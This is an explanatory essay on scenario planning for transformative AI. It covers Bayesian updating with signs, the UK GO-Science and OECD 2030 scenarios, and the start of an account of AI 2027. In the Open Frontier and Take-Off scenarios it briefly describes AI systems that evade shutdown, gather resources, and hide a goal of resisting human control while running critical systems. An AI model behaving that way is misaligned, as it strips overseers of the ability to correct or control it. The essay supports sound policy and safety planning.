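# Scenario planning for transformative AI: how governments, firms and researchers might react, and which early signs to watch

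## What scenario planning is and how evidence changes the odds

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with much confidence. Planners describe several ways events might go, work out how each of their options would fare in each, and look for options that do acceptably well in many of them. They call such an option robust, even if it is not the best choice in any of them. Military analysts began using the method in the 1950s, and large companies followed. In the 2020s, researchers and AI companies have applied it to advanced artificial intelligence, whose speed of progress and effects on work, security and politics are unusually hard to foresee.

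A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. People can use it to test plans without thinking it likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or when, ideally with a probability. "There is a 30 percent chance that AI will do half of all office work by 2035" is a forecast, and someone can check it in 2035. A scenario might describe a country where AI does half of all office work, including the country's tax revenue, unemployment and elections.

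### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, adds that the changes must be irreversible and broad enough to affect all of society. Both definitions specify the effects of AI but not the type of technology, so a collection of narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, could meet them.

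Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to an AI system's ability, often the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but usage varies. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) require only that a system perform as well as or better than humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and they note that no definition is universally accepted. Researchers at Google DeepMind define "competent AGI" as performing at least as well as half of skilled adults. Two people can therefore agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

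After a company builds such a system, society changes only as firms, governments and people start using it, a process called diffusion. Convergence Analysis thinks diffusion may be quick, and points to the estimated 100 million monthly users that ChatGPT gained within two months of its launch. That is weak evidence about transformation, because trying a chatbot takes little effort, while a bank that hands its lending decisions to AI has to change procedures, contracts and liability.

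### Why forecasts are not enough

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. To estimate the chance that a new drug will pass its trials, for example, they can check what share of earlier drugs passed. Corin Katzke, in a 2024 review of scenario methods for Convergence Analysis, notes that many questions about AI risk have no similar past cases to count, because humanity has never gone through a transition to transformative AI.

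Expert opinion does not fill the gap. In a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Katzke cites, answers to many questions varied so widely that only a few could be close to the truth. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, so averaging them does not solve the problem. Practised forecasters have done little better. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus found that the site's predictions narrowly beat chance. Other analysts, using different questions, rated the site's record on AI more highly but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament on existential risks. Domain experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, argued with each other for months, but their estimates of the risk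 from AI did not converge.

Katzke still sees a place for forecasting, and he treats scenarios as a way to find out which questions deserve a forecast. If one safety policy works only when AI progress is slow and another only when it is fast, the speed of progress is a critical uncertainty, an unknown that would change which plan is best, and forecasters should focus on it. If a single policy worked at either speed, planners wouldn't need the forecast to choose it. Few policies work that broadly, and Katzke concedes that planners will often have to judge which group of scenarios is more likely, although scenario planning postpones and narrows that judgement.

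### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn developed scenario planning in the 1950s while working for the US military at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. He wrote accounts of the future as if by people living in it and looking back, and called them scenarios. In France during the same period, the philosopher Gaston Berger described futures that a government might want and used them to guide public policy.

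The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up scenarios in the late 1960s, and Pierre Wack made them a working tool of its strategy in the early 1970s. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes how Shell's planners wrote several futures, from one in which producer states restricted the oil supply to one in which growth continued without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption. By 1981, 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning, according to a survey cited in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

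Practitioners have since settled on some tests of quality, which Abdelwahed and colleagues collect. A scenario should be plausible, meaning it can happen, and internally consistent. It should bear on a decision the organisation faces and challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure, because planners learn little more from three variations on one base case than from one.

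### Ways of building a set of scenarios

The simplest way to build scenarios is to vary one unknown. The economist Anton Korinek wrote three scenarios that differ in when AGI arrives: in about five years, in about 20, or not within the period of the plan, so that business continues as usual. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, varied the difficulty of making advanced AI safe. It planned to develop better safety techniques and better ways of measuring how safe a system is. If the problem is easy, the techniques help developers train beneficial systems and the measurements confirm that those systems are safe. If it is insoluble, the techniques fail, and Anthropic would need the measurements to convince everybody else of that. Measurement is useful in both cases and in the intermediate one, so it is a good example of a robust option.

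To build a scenario grid, planners usually pick the two unknowns they consider most uncertain, take two opposite extremes for each and write a story for each of the four combinations. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The oil cartel either holds together or splits, and the Middle East either stays at peace or goes to war. War with a united cartel leads to an embargo, while peace with a divided cartel leads to continued growth.

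Planners can include intermediate cases as well as extremes. Katzke combines Korinek's three arrival dates for AGI with Anthropic's three levels of AI safety difficulty to form a grid of nine scenarios. Considering both factors can change which date a planner prefers. On timing alone, a planner may well prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, because there is more time to prepare. But if safety proves easy, the benefits may outweigh the risks, and the earlier date may be better.

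Every further unknown multiplies the number of combinations. Hua and Belfield (2023), in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, asked whether European competition law could still restrain AI developers as the technology changes. Katzke counts three possible values each for the key input (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of leading developers. There are six more for the type of developer (companies or states) and the relationship between developers (rivalrous or cooperative) taken together. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, too many to think through carefully, so Hua and Belfield examined the variables one at a time. This was enough for a useful answer. In an earlier version of the work, CSER's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI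 Development Scenarios* (2022), the law remains a strong means of control in some scenarios and becomes much weaker in others. But examining the variables separately misses interactions like the one between timing and safety.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) went much further in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*. They defined 14 dimensions, including AI capability, the intensity of the race between states, which region leads and the state of international governance. The dimensions have 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, too many for a person to examine one by one.

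To shrink this number, Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis. The analyst lists every value of every dimension, judges which values can occur together, and lets a computer discard the combinations that do not fit. For example, one company cannot have a monopoly on advanced AI while hundreds of equally capable developers compete. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts in government and business and used their answers to decide which values fit together. Four scenarios remained, named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". The experts were more confident about a future in which many AI systems interact than about one with a single powerful AI agent.

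Katzke's objection to this reduction is hard to answer. The links between the values come from expert forecasts, so the four scenarios describe clusters of expert opinion and are only as reliable as the experts. Planners turned to scenarios because experts had proved unreliable about AI. If the people surveyed share a blind spot, the computer will discard the futures that planners most need to consider, and the size of the original number may make the result seem more reliable than it is. One partial remedy would be to ask experts only which values contradict each other, which is easier to judge than which values will occur and rules out fewer futures.

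Other researchers keep all the unknowns and model how they affect one another. Katzke describes a project by Clarke and colleagues that links 26 factors in a diagram, with arrows showing how each influences the others and the probability of an existential catastrophe. To assess a policy, the analyst changes one factor and follows the arrows to see the effect. Katzke thinks the approach is fragile because a mistake in the arrows spreads through the whole diagram and nobody has seen the events it models.

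Abdelwahed and colleagues use a program to build scenarios. It starts from a description of the present and a list of possible events, then searches for every outcome it can reach in a limited number of steps. They tried it on six countries as of 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, which allows 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight narratives. These put five of the 15 pairs at war, including all three wars that broke out among the six countries by January 2026. The result is encouraging but not a true forecast, because the researchers published their rules after those wars had begun, and hindsight may have helped them choose which events to allow.

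A planner can also follow one path in great detail. To write down what a government does in a particular month, the planner must decide what the government knows by then, who advises it and what it can afford, and doing so exposes mistakes in a general plan. But each added detail makes the story as a whole less likely to come true, even as it makes the story more convincing. In a tabletop game, people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis, and their choices, which the designer does not control, determine the plot.

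All these methods reason forwards from the present, but planners can also start with an outcome and work backwards. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies pair ordinary scenario analysis with the fishbone method, in which a team writes down a disaster and repeatedly asks how it might occur until it reaches causes that somebody can act on. Katzke prefers to start with success, using a "theory of victory" that describes how the world avoids catastrophe. He argues that planners will find it easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many.

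He wants such a theory to be plausible, to guide action and to be sustainable, and he illustrates the last condition with a calculation. If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays at 1 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A policy that keeps the risk low and constant therefore gives people more time, but something else must reduce the risk further.

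### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Companies other than Shell also have success stories about scenario planning. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc. and its 3,500 shops in 2001, after a scenario of a deregulated, global market persuaded its managers to invest in retail. We can't tell from such stories what the managers would have done without the exercise, and firms that prepared for the wrong future have little reason to publicize it.

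There is little controlled evidence on scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues found three experiments on managerial judgement in the literature, all with students. Two of them reached opposite results on confidence. Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges around their estimates after working with scenarios, a sign of lower confidence, but he had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did have one, and found that psychology students became more confident in their long-range forecasts. The third experiment, Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), is the most favourable. It tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than conventional planning tools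 did, though the students rated that quality themselves.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran field experiments with people who do such planning for a living. At three American transport agencies, executives and officials judged real investments in roads, ports and railways over a 30-year horizon. They gave their opinions before seeing any scenario, after a morning working within one scenario, and after hearing about all of them. At a seaport, 70 percent of the judgements changed by the end of the day. Average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814, so the workshop did not correct overconfidence.

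The morning session had a more troubling effect. The researchers had assigned participants to scenarios at random, and participants' opinions tended to shift to match the scenario they were given. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of its members' changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgements. When it had found the investment wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent of all changed judgements. People who study one future start to plan for it, whether or not it is the likely one.

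At the third agency, experts chose between fixed projects and looser funding commitments. After they had seen several scenarios, support for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. This is the best evidence that the method works as its advocates hope, but Phadnis and colleagues could not set up a control group because the agencies needed every expert's advice. A day of ordinary discussion might have produced some of the same shift.

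In one experiment, reading scenarios made people's forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students to forecast demand for phones and tablets from 20 weeks of sales figures. The researchers had generated the figures as random variation around a constant 125 units, so they knew the right answer. Students who saw only the figures missed it by 17 units on average. Students who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario missed it by 23 to 24, and were just as overconfident as the rest. Goodwin and colleagues suspect that these students focused on whichever scenario matched the latest figure and ignored the other, so that a random rise in sales looked like the start of a boom. Forecasting next week's phone sales is very different from planning for transformative AI, but a reader could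 make the same error by seeing one impressive new model and favouring the scenario with the fastest progress.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues have run three more controlled experiments on scenario planning, but their 2023 paper, *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, leaves the results to later papers. In October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues still described the evidence that scenario planning counters bias as mixed. Planners can reasonably use scenarios to compare options and find flexible ones, but these experiments give no reason to believe that reading scenarios teaches people how likely each one is.

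### How a sign changes the odds

To update the odds of each scenario, planners need evidence and a rule for using it. An indicator is something observable whose value they expect to differ between scenarios, such as the share of firms that have handed a whole job to AI. A trigger is a level of the indicator at which they review the plan or act. They need to agree on that level in advance because people who have already seen the number can easily find a reason to discount it.

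How much an observation should move anyone depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one scenario than under another. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns this into new odds:

**odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio**

With more than two scenarios it is easier to work with probabilities. Multiply the starting probability of each scenario by the probability of the observation under that scenario, then divide each product by the sum of all of them. In symbols, for a scenario S and evidence E:

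**P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) ÷ P(E)**

Here P(S) is the scenario's starting probability, P(E | S) is the probability of the evidence if that scenario is true, and P(E) is the sum of P(S) × P(E | S) over all the scenarios.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. A ministry considers three scenarios for AI progress, slow, steady and fast, and gives them probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent. The sign it chooses to watch for is an AI system running a large software project for a month without human help by the end of next year. The ministry's advisers put the probability of this at 0.1 if progress is slow, 0.3 if it is steady and 0.8 if it is fast.

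| Scenario | Starting probability | Probability of the sign | After the sign appears | After the deadline passes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 0.1 | 5% | 31% |
| Steady | 50% | 0.3 | 37% | 59% |
| Fast | 30% | 0.8 | 59% | 10% |

If the sign appears, the three products are 0.02, 0.15 and 0.24, and their sum is 0.41. Dividing each by 0.41 gives about 5, 37 and 59 percent, which add up to 101 because of rounding. The fast scenario moves from second most likely to most likely. Its likelihood ratio against the slow scenario is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8, so the odds of fast against slow rise from 3 to 2 to 12 to 1.

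The sign's absence is also evidence. Its probabilities under the three scenarios are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the same steps give about 31, 59 and 10 percent. The fast scenario loses two thirds of its probability. The absence counts as evidence only because the ministry set a deadline. Without one, a believer in fast progress could always say that the sign is about to appear, however long it has been absent.

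Suppose the ministry had instead chosen a sign with a probability of 0.9 in all three scenarios, such as some company releasing a model with higher test scores than the last. The products are 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27, which add up to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 gives 20, 50 and 30 percent, the same probabilities the ministry started with. A sign that planners expect equally in every scenario doesn't help them work out which one they are in, however dramatic it looks in the news. Much reporting on AI covers signs like this. To judge a headline, planners can ask how surprising it would have been if the rival scenario were true.

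The result is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and for transformative AI those are judgements. If the advisers had put the probability of the sign under fast progress at 0.5 instead of 0.8, its appearance would have raised the probability of the fast scenario to 47 percent, not 59. A more common mistake is counting the same news twice. A second, independent sign with the same probabilities would raise the fast scenario to 80 percent, but two newspaper reports of one laboratory result count as a single sign, so the probability should stay at 59 percent.

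Many practitioners refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios and treat them all as equally plausible, because they fear that managers will read only the most likely one. They can still use likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a sign favours one scenario over another and require no starting probabilities. Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the scenarios on the list. When something happens that was improbable under all of them, the rule will still rank one of them as most probable, but the planners would do better to write a new scenario.

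## The UK government's five scenarios and the OECD's four

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It describes five scenarios that Britain might face in 2030, and GO-Science wants all departments to use them in planning. Four months earlier, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) set out four scenarios for the same year for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD scenarios cover only AI capabilities. Neither report gives probabilities for its scenarios.

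### How GO-Science arrived at five worlds

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 and consulted more than 70 people in industry, universities and government. It chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how states get on. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, giving 32 combinations. It cut these to 13 by morphological analysis, the method that Kilian and colleagues used, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so a scenario's absence from the set doesn't suggest that it is improbable.

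The 2026 edition keeps this method but uses six uncertainties. GO-Science separated job losses from AI adoption, because firms can use it heavily without dismissing many people. It worked with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Thirteen government bodies took part in workshops, and the outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek.

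GO-Science first sorts its scenarios by AI capability. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. If it continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other five uncertainties produce different scenarios at similar levels of capability. GO-Science advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, partly because AI could transform society before anyone builds AGI.

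A six-axis chart for each world shows its score, from 1 to 5, on every uncertainty.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

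The scores are judgements, and 1 and 5 mark the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems much better than those of 2026, and a security score of 5 still includes some malicious use. Because a high score means better security but more labour displacement, a larger shape on the chart does not mean a better scenario overall.

Some futures are missing from the table, so a department can't use it to test its plans against them. No scenario combines very capable AI with low adoption, or very fast progress with good security. GO-Science generally assumes that better AI brings wider use, though it concedes that law, culture or limited access could prevent this.

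### What happens in each world

All five scenarios assume that the British government takes no new action, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. The scenarios place no such limit on anyone else.

In **Slow Burn**, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and of good data on specialised work. AI writes nearly all code but is weak at open-ended tasks. AI share prices fall in 2028 and many start-ups collapse. The surviving developers concentrate on products and infrastructure and compete on price, which suits China. Most firms limit what AI may do on its own, partly because of public opposition. Job losses stay mostly in junior posts. Governments use trade controls to keep important AI inputs from rivals. States launch frequent cyberattacks, but defences generally keep pace.

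AI is no more capable in **Open Frontier**, but conflict in East Asia has disrupted the chip supply. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, because they are cheaper and need less computing power. Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the US and Europe, and Western regulators have little control over them. Attackers remove the safeguards and automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers, who generally find other work but often at much lower pay.

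**Augmented Growth** is the most comfortable scenario. AI could do most of a remote worker's tasks, but laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most of them. Several American companies lead AI development, and the US government influences them without taking them over. Most firms keep their staff and use AI to produce more, so unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as they did in the 2000s. After some dangerous accidents, developers have made AI much safer. Allies including the EU and the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have agreed on safety standards but struggle to confirm that other countries comply.

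In the **Transformation Economy**, AI reaches the same level in 2029, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work. Unemployment reaches recession levels, consumers spend less and profits flow abroad, which cancels almost all the growth Britain expected from AI. Income tax receipts fall and welfare spending rises. The AI systems are generally safe. Countries without leading developers rely on foreign AI, and some can keep access only if they are on good terms with the supplier's government.

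In **Take-Off**, AI systems automate AI research and improve themselves very quickly. The leading American companies partner with their government, which gets the best systems first. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public later still. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind, so both sides neglect safety. During training, the leading system picked up a goal of resisting human control. It hides this goal and now runs critical systems. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment exceeds recession levels and the gains go mainly to asset owners.

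Augmented Growth and the Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but Augmented Growth has an economic boom and the Transformation Economy is close to recession. The difference comes from how far firms replace people, how many developers compete and where the profits go. A ministry that watched only AI test results could not tell which of the two scenarios it was in. GO-Science has not fully modelled these economic outcomes. It assumes that mass unemployment stifles growth in the Transformation Economy, while investment and spending by the rich keep growth high in Take-Off. It says that modelling work is under way.

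### Testing a policy against all five

GO-Science draws seven findings from its five scenarios. AI will keep improving. It could bring large benefits, but without government action it could also do serious and possibly existential harm. It may displace many knowledge workers. A few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, adoption will rise unevenly, and countries outside the US and China will depend on access and partnerships.

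Departments can use the scenarios in three ways. They can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. They can introduce a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone trusted, and see whether a plan still works. Or they can stress-test one policy against all five scenarios, asking where it fails and who gains or loses, and look for changes that help in several of them.

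Suppose a health department wants to sign a ten-year contract with one leading American developer to supply AI to every hospital.

- In Slow Burn, prices fall and rivals catch up, so the department overpays.
- It overpays by more in Open Frontier, where hospitals could run a cheap open-weight model, although they would then need their own staff to keep it secure.
- The contract does well in Augmented Growth. Computing power is scarce, and a guaranteed share of it keeps hospital services running while other buyers wait.
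- In the Transformation Economy, the department may have picked one of the developers that collapse. If it picked a survivor, it depends on a company whose government can restrict access.
- In Take-Off, new systems reach Britain months late. The more hospital work the department has handed over, the more a system with hidden goals controls.

A right to leave after three years, patient records that another supplier can read, and staff who can run a ward without AI would all help in four of the five scenarios. In Augmented Growth, the department might lose its place in the queue for computing power by insisting on them. It could reduce that risk by buying guaranteed capacity for three years instead of ten. Someone planning from a single forecast of steady progress would probably not have arrived at that contract.

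The real Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios, and GO-Science presents the department's work as an example to follow. The department assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how Britain would deploy it, govern it and profit from it. It kept only Augmented Growth, the Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and AI companies. Leaving out both slow scenarios is a serious weakness, because those are the ones in which the department overpays in the contract example. The field experiments by Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that officials who study only advanced AI may come to assume it will arrive.

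### What changed between 2023 and 2026

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) was the first set. GO-Science wrote it quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and warned that parts of it might soon be out of date. It is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. An annex to the new edition lists what GO-Science has changed since.

The slowest scenario was then called "AI Disappoints", in which investors lose interest and look for the next big development. GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies would find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed. "AI Wild West", the predecessor of Open Frontier, had a capability score of 3, in the middle of the range. Open Frontier scores 1 and counts as a slowdown. Because the scores are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible, the drop shows how much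 expectations have risen.

The scenarios' treatment of jobs also changed. In the first set, narrow systems, built for a limited range of tasks, started to disrupt the workforce, and adoption scored only 3. In the new set, general systems do most of a remote worker's tasks, and adoption scores 5 because large job losses require a great many firms to use AI. The old score was probably always a mistake, since firms cannot replace staff with systems they have not adopted.

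The revision also left departments without a scenario for testing policies against very advanced AI that anyone can download. The first set included "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which developers release highly capable open-source models and a mix of accidents and misuse does serious damage. GO-Science merged that scenario into Take-Off, where the notable developers have stopped releasing such models.

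GO-Science left favourable futures out of the first set because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios did not include. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 for balance. GO-Science identified three "low regret" areas for policy in the first set: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use AI safely, and working with other countries. It avoids recommending policies in the new findings.

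After three years, GO-Science rewrote every scenario, but the list of uncertainties needed only small adjustments. Planners elsewhere could reasonably keep their own list of uncertainties for several years and revise their scenarios often.

### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues ask a narrower question, how capable the best AI will be in mid-2030, and answer it in more detail. They use nine scales that the OECD developed with AI researchers and psychologists. Each runs from 1 to 5, and level 5 is roughly human performance. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. The last two rows of the table give the length of task that AI would complete in at least half of attempts, measured by how long the task would take an expert.

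| | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
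| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over a month |
| Web navigation task | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | over a month |

Each trajectory has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed once researchers had found the easy ones, computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster. Eight variants allow for uneven progress, such as AI that excels at digital work but forgets what it learns on the job.

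Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons for and against each path. Progress could stall if making models larger stops improving results, or if training in step-by-step reasoning helps only with subjects like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. As evidence against a stall, they note that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Acceleration depends largely on AI speeding up its own development, and the evidence on that was mixed in 2025. Programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26 percent faster in one group of trials. In another trial, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent, though they believed it had helped.

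The task lengths come from simple extrapolation. For a stall, Hobbs and colleagues double the length that AI could manage in 2025. For the other paths, they slow, keep or speed up the rate at which task lengths have been doubling. For software, starting at about two hours in October 2025 and doubling every seven months gives roughly 560 hours by July 2030. This matches the table's 24 days only if each day is counted as 24 hours. At 40 hours a week, it is 14 weeks of work, much more than most readers would guess from "24 days".

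Newer measurements already exceed some of the table's figures. GO-Science cites estimates from the research organisation METR that the length of tasks AI can complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. Twelve hours is three times the stall scenario's figure for 2030. Progress could still plateau later, as Hobbs and colleagues note, but for software the plateau would be above the 2025 level.

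METR's two figures also imply that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every three months. From 12 hours in February 2026, each doubling could take more than nine months and the length would still reach 560 hours by July 2030, so progress in software could slow to a third of its recent pace and still match the "progress continues" path. The figures are for well-defined software tasks at a 50 percent success rate, and GO-Science warns that the results do not carry over to messier work.

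Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the OECD's expert group on AI futures reviewed the scenarios. The nine specialists expected something between slower and continued progress, but they had little confidence in their predictions and all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some considered superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even in several decades. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios.

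GO-Science rules out a true stall, because its lowest capability score already assumes AI much better than that of 2026. A department that uses only the British set therefore never tests one. The British trajectories otherwise closely resemble the OECD's upper three, but the resemblance should add little confidence in either set, because the two groups shared evidence and people. GO-Science lists the OECD paper among its references, and Hamish Hobbs, the paper's lead author, advised on the British scenarios. One of the nine OECD interviewees works at the AI Security Institute, which helped write the British scenarios. The OECD group also consulted the team that wrote the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs and GO-Science cites.

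### What a minister loses without probabilities

GO-Science does not assess how likely its five scenarios are. It argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by "collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This restraint is sensible, because experts who distrust their own predictions would produce numbers that look firmer than they are. Ministers might also ignore the Take-Off scenario if their advisers rated it unlikely. And GO-Science expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios, so the five can't have percentages that add up to 100.

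But its general claim goes too far. GO-Science also tells departments to work out what to monitor to see which future is approaching. Monitoring would be pointless if data could not show that one future was more likely than another. The worlds overlap, but the three capability trajectories largely exclude one another, so forecasters could assign probabilities to the trajectories alone.

Both sets also suggest that some scenarios are more likely than others, but neither gives probabilities. GO-Science expects a few companies to keep dominating advanced AI until 2030, which counts against Open Frontier. The OECD's interviewees favoured the two middle scenarios. Readers will supply their own probabilities, often without noticing. Someone who treats the five British scenarios as equally likely gives a slowdown 40 percent, continued progress 40 percent and take-off 20 percent, only because GO-Science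 wrote two scenarios for each of the first two outcomes and one for the third. The health department left out the slowdown scenarios, in effect giving them no weight.

The loss matters most when a minister has to decide how much to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of Take-Off is above 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5 percent. The minister only has to judge whether the probability is above 5 percent, so advisers who put the probability at 10 and 40 percent would both buy the safeguard. Scenarios without probabilities are good for finding such safeguards, and a department could then ask forecasters about the few that are expensive, much as Katzke proposes.

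### Which signs the two sets offer

GO-Science asks departments to work out for themselves what they would need to measure. Hobbs and colleagues come closer to naming observable signs, because anyone can compare their task lengths with new test results. But they give values only for mid-2030, set no triggers and cover only capability.

The gap between closed and open-weight models helps distinguish the five GO-Science scenarios. GO-Science puts it at about three months today. It narrows in both slow worlds and grows to around 18 months in the Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, the public gets only systems that are about six months behind the best. Business use of AI also varies. About one British firm in four uses AI in 2026, compared with around half in Augmented Growth and a majority in the Transformation Economy. Some of the most striking developments are poor signs because they occur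 in most of the scenarios. AI writes all or nearly all code in at least four of the five, and opponents of AI protest or campaign against it in three.

The two middle scenarios call for very different budgets but may be hard to tell apart in time. In the Transformation Economy, large shifts in employment begin only in 2029, so a finance ministry that waits for unemployment to rise would have a year or less to prepare before 2030. It would do better to watch how many companies still compete at the forefront of AI, and whether firms that adopt AI keep hiring junior staff.

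## AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast and its grading

The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, wrote out one fast future month by month in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It resembles GO-Science's Take-Off scenario but has dates and quantities that anyone can check. Although it is written as a scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they have graded it twice against real events.

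### How the AI Futures Project built the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop games and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they finished described a disaster, so they also wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

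The title misled many readers. When AI 2027 came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, were later. The most likely year and the median can differ widely. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less can still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

Separate estimates of computing power, timelines and takeoff support the story. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. Agent-1, the first important AI in the story, takes 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as many.

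AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a version of the same forecast for a research forum, assumes that no war, pandemic, supply failure or deliberate slowdown interferes.

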